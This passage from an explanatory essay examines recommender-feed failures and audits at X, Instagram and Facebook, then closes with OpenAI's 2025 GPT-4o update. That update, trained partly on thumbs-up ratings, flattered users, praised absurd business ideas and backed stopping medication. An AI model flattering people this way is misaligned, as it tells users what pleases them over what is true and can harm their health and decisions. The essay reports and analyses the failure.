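One outside check suggests that the feed changed in the intended direction. For *Twitter Thoughts For You*, Zvi Mowshowitz had an AI model count the posts in his feed before and after the announcement. Accounts he followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items, up from 27%. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance if the items were independent, but posts in a feed come in clusters, and the data came from one person's account. The count also covered everyone he followed, whereas X's change concerned people who follow each other. Mowshowitz thought the feed had improved greatly and found other users' praise nearly universal.

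A larger share of friends in a feed does not necessarily make it better, and the experiments on X's two feeds showed that earlier rankings partly determine whom people follow. A randomized comparison could show whether people had more conversations with friends or fewer hostile ones with strangers. Interference between users would make the results harder to interpret, because a user whose own ranking had not changed would still get more replies from friends whose ranking had.

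Bier stepped down about three weeks after the announcement and stayed on as an adviser, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Head of Product at X steps down*. By then Musk had promised to publish X's code. PPC Land reported that he had already committed in January to monthly releases, but the next major one came in May. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

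This time X published much more. The August 13 release included the weights in use and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). According to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*, the public code grew to 10 to 15 times its previous size, and X introduced a tool that lets users check whether its systems have limited the reach of their posts.

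Outsiders have since been able to follow some changes week by week. Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, described the early December 2026 version in a thread on X, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. According to Mick, a reply from a mutual follower is now worth 20 points. The August weights gave an ordinary reply 5 points. The extra points are a hand-written rule favoring mutual followers, in a system that X had described as leaving relevance to the model, whether or not they were part of the July repair.

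The weight of "not interested", a button for rejecting a post, went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. A like has a weight of 0.708. A predicted 1% chance that someone will reject a post therefore subtracts 0.56 points, which cancels out a 79% chance that they will like it. Small errors in predicting a rare reaction can therefore change a post's ranking substantially.

X also began to address the old problem of rewarding posts for provoking replies. In November it added a label for posts that push people to respond. According to X's notes, predicted replies to these posts do not count toward their rank. By December the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates for each feed. But the last switch needed to apply the rule is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

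Another rule appears to have applied to replies it was not meant to cover. X automatically labels some replies as spam for 30 days, including those that arrive very quickly after a post. Until late November, a person's answers in a conversation could get the same label unless she had a large account. X then exempted answers to people who had mentioned her by name, and in December it exempted answers to anyone who had replied to her. Such flaws are easier to find in published rules than in a trained model, because a reader can compare each rule with the case it is meant to cover.

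In October Musk announced two more changes meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Such frequent changes make the July repair harder to evaluate, because any later improvement in the feed has several possible causes.

### Violent videos on Instagram

Users found a fault on Instagram much faster. On February 26, 2025, people around the world reported that Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, was showing them killings, severe injuries and corpses. Some said they saw these videos even with the app's sensitive-content filter at its strictest setting. Within about a day, Meta apologized and said it had fixed an error that showed "some users" videos that should not have been recommended.

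Meta did not say what the error was, when it began or how many people saw the videos. It denied that the error was connected to its decision the month before to relax its moderation rules. If the error started shortly before the complaints, the detection lag was a day or less. Anyone who saw a video of a killing could easily tell that something was wrong, whereas an X user could not tell from a feed full of strangers' posts that an input was missing.

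The speed of the repair suggests a software fault, perhaps in the filters that should remove violent videos after the model has scored them, but this is a guess. Without an internal account like the leaked report on Facebook's downranking failure, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2025 error was new or an old one that had suddenly become visible.

### New accounts and antisemitic posts

In November 2026, the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, made a different complaint about Instagram. It had opened several new accounts and searched for subjects related to Jewish people. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After testers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly every post on the account's home feed was antisemitic, and more than half of those posts came from verified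 accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026), writing for the technology site Futurism in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, repeated some of the searches and got similar results.

She then ran her own test, starting with searches for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism". The results mixed hateful posts with harmless ones, such as a travel video about beautiful synagogues. She opened some antisemitic posts and scrolled through the accounts behind them but did not like, share or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour, as she recounts in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026). When she repeated the neutral searches, almost all the results were bigoted posts. The system had also begun to recommend racist, anti-Muslim and misogynist material.

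A recommender has very little data on a new account, so a few choices have a large effect. If someone opens six hateful posts out of curiosity and has opened only ten posts in all, those six make up 60% of the system's record of her. They would make up about 0.6% if she had already opened 1,000 others, and would probably change her feed much less.

Meta made a version of this objection, telling Futurism that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". Like earlier sock-puppet audits, the tests do not show what typical users see. But real people open new accounts every day, and some of them look up a religion and open a shocking result. Harrison Dupré's test would have been more informative with a second account that made the same searches but opened only the harmless posts. Comparing the two feeds would have shown how much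 of the result came from the posts she opened and how much from the system's response to the search terms.

Meta had also said that the Nexus Project's report contained factual inaccuracies, and that the prevalence of posts breaking its rules on hateful conduct had stayed consistent since 2025. The claim about prevalence could be true without contradicting the test. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a feed that is 90% hateful. If everyone sees the same number of posts, this adds only 0.009 percentage points to the share of hateful posts across the platform. A platform-wide average therefore reveals little about individual feeds. It also counts only posts that Meta's rules prohibit and its methods recognize, and Meta said it was still improving its detection of coded antisemitic language.

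The Nexus Project blames Meta's relaxed moderation since January 2025. Meta says it removed none of its specific protections against antisemitism. Without results from the same test before that date, nobody can tell when the recommender began showing antisemitic material to new accounts, or whether it contributed more than looser moderation did. AI video generation has also made such material cheaper to produce, so the recommender may have had more of it to recommend.

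### Asking the feed for something else

On October 13, 2026, Meta introduced controls on Facebook that let people describe in their own words what they want to see. A language model interprets the request, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. The recommender researcher Christoph Trattner discusses the new controls in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). A request such as "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier to write than to express through menu options.

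A written request is also harder to check than a menu setting. A user who uses a menu to exclude a topic can check whether posts on that topic still appear. With a written request, the system first has to determine what counts as a disaster video, and it may interpret her request differently than she intended. Trattner thinks the controls should show how a request was interpreted and let the user correct the interpretation.

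Trattner is mainly concerned about what happens later, because Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. He imagines a woman who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. She can ask it to stop, but if she then watches another video on the subject, her behavior conflicts with her request. If the system treats the request as just another signal, it may gradually have less effect. Trattner argues that when someone pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month regardless of what they click on.

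Evidence on older controls is discouraging. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla analyzed recommendations to about 22,000 volunteers who used YouTube's feedback buttons. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%. Instagram's "Not Interested" control had very few users. Written requests may attract more users and let them express more, but the ranking may still not reflect those requests.

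Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a baseline. The baseline is essential because news topics fade on their own. If disaster videos fall by half in the month after a request, but fall just as much for similar users who made no request, the request had no effect. Meta could run this test by honoring some requests immediately and others after a short delay. An outsider could approximate it with pairs of identical accounts, only one of which makes the request.

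### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chatbots can also learn from people's reactions. ChatGPT writes its answers instead of choosing from existing content, but users can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Over the following weekend, users posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

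On May 2, OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI thought that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Adding user ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

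An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the flattering one 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. If ratings make up half, the candid answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Training then favors flattery, although only the weight given to ratings has changed.

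OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was very unlikely to correct the new reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

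*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. After the failure, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good.

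### How far the comparison with recommenders goes

The GPT-4o case closely resembles YouTube's experience with clicks. In both cases, the company rewarded a reaction that was easy to collect, the system learned to produce more of it, and the result looked like success on the usual tests. The GPT-4o case also casts doubt on the surveys that YouTube and Facebook adopted as a remedy, because a thumbs-up is also a stated opinion, and training on it still encouraged flattery.

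OpenAI's case is less like a recommender failure when it comes to the feedback loop. A recommender that retrains on its own log can repeat an error many times without anyone deciding to release a new version. OpenAI's ratings also came from conversations with its own models, but its explanation does not describe flattering answers earning ratings that then trained an even more flattering model. The company withdrew the update before that could happen. On the published evidence, the ratings were a poor proxy that could have led to a feedback loop.

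Withdrawing the model also worked better than it would have for a feed. OpenAI still had the earlier model, and restoring it removed the behavior, though it couldn't undo any effect on people who had already acted on the advice. By the time Facebook changed its weights back, political parties had already changed their campaigns and publishers had changed their headlines. X can put friends' posts back into the ranking, but some of those friends may have stopped posting when nobody replied.

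The greatest difference is that a single answer from the updated GPT-4o was enough to show a user the flattery. Everyone who used the update got the same model, so people could compare examples within hours. Nobody could have discovered from one timeline that Twitter amplified Canadian Conservatives more than Liberals. The change in GPT-4o was also sudden. If flattery had increased slightly with each of several updates, users would have had no clear before and after to compare, and OpenAI's tests at the time did not measure flattery.
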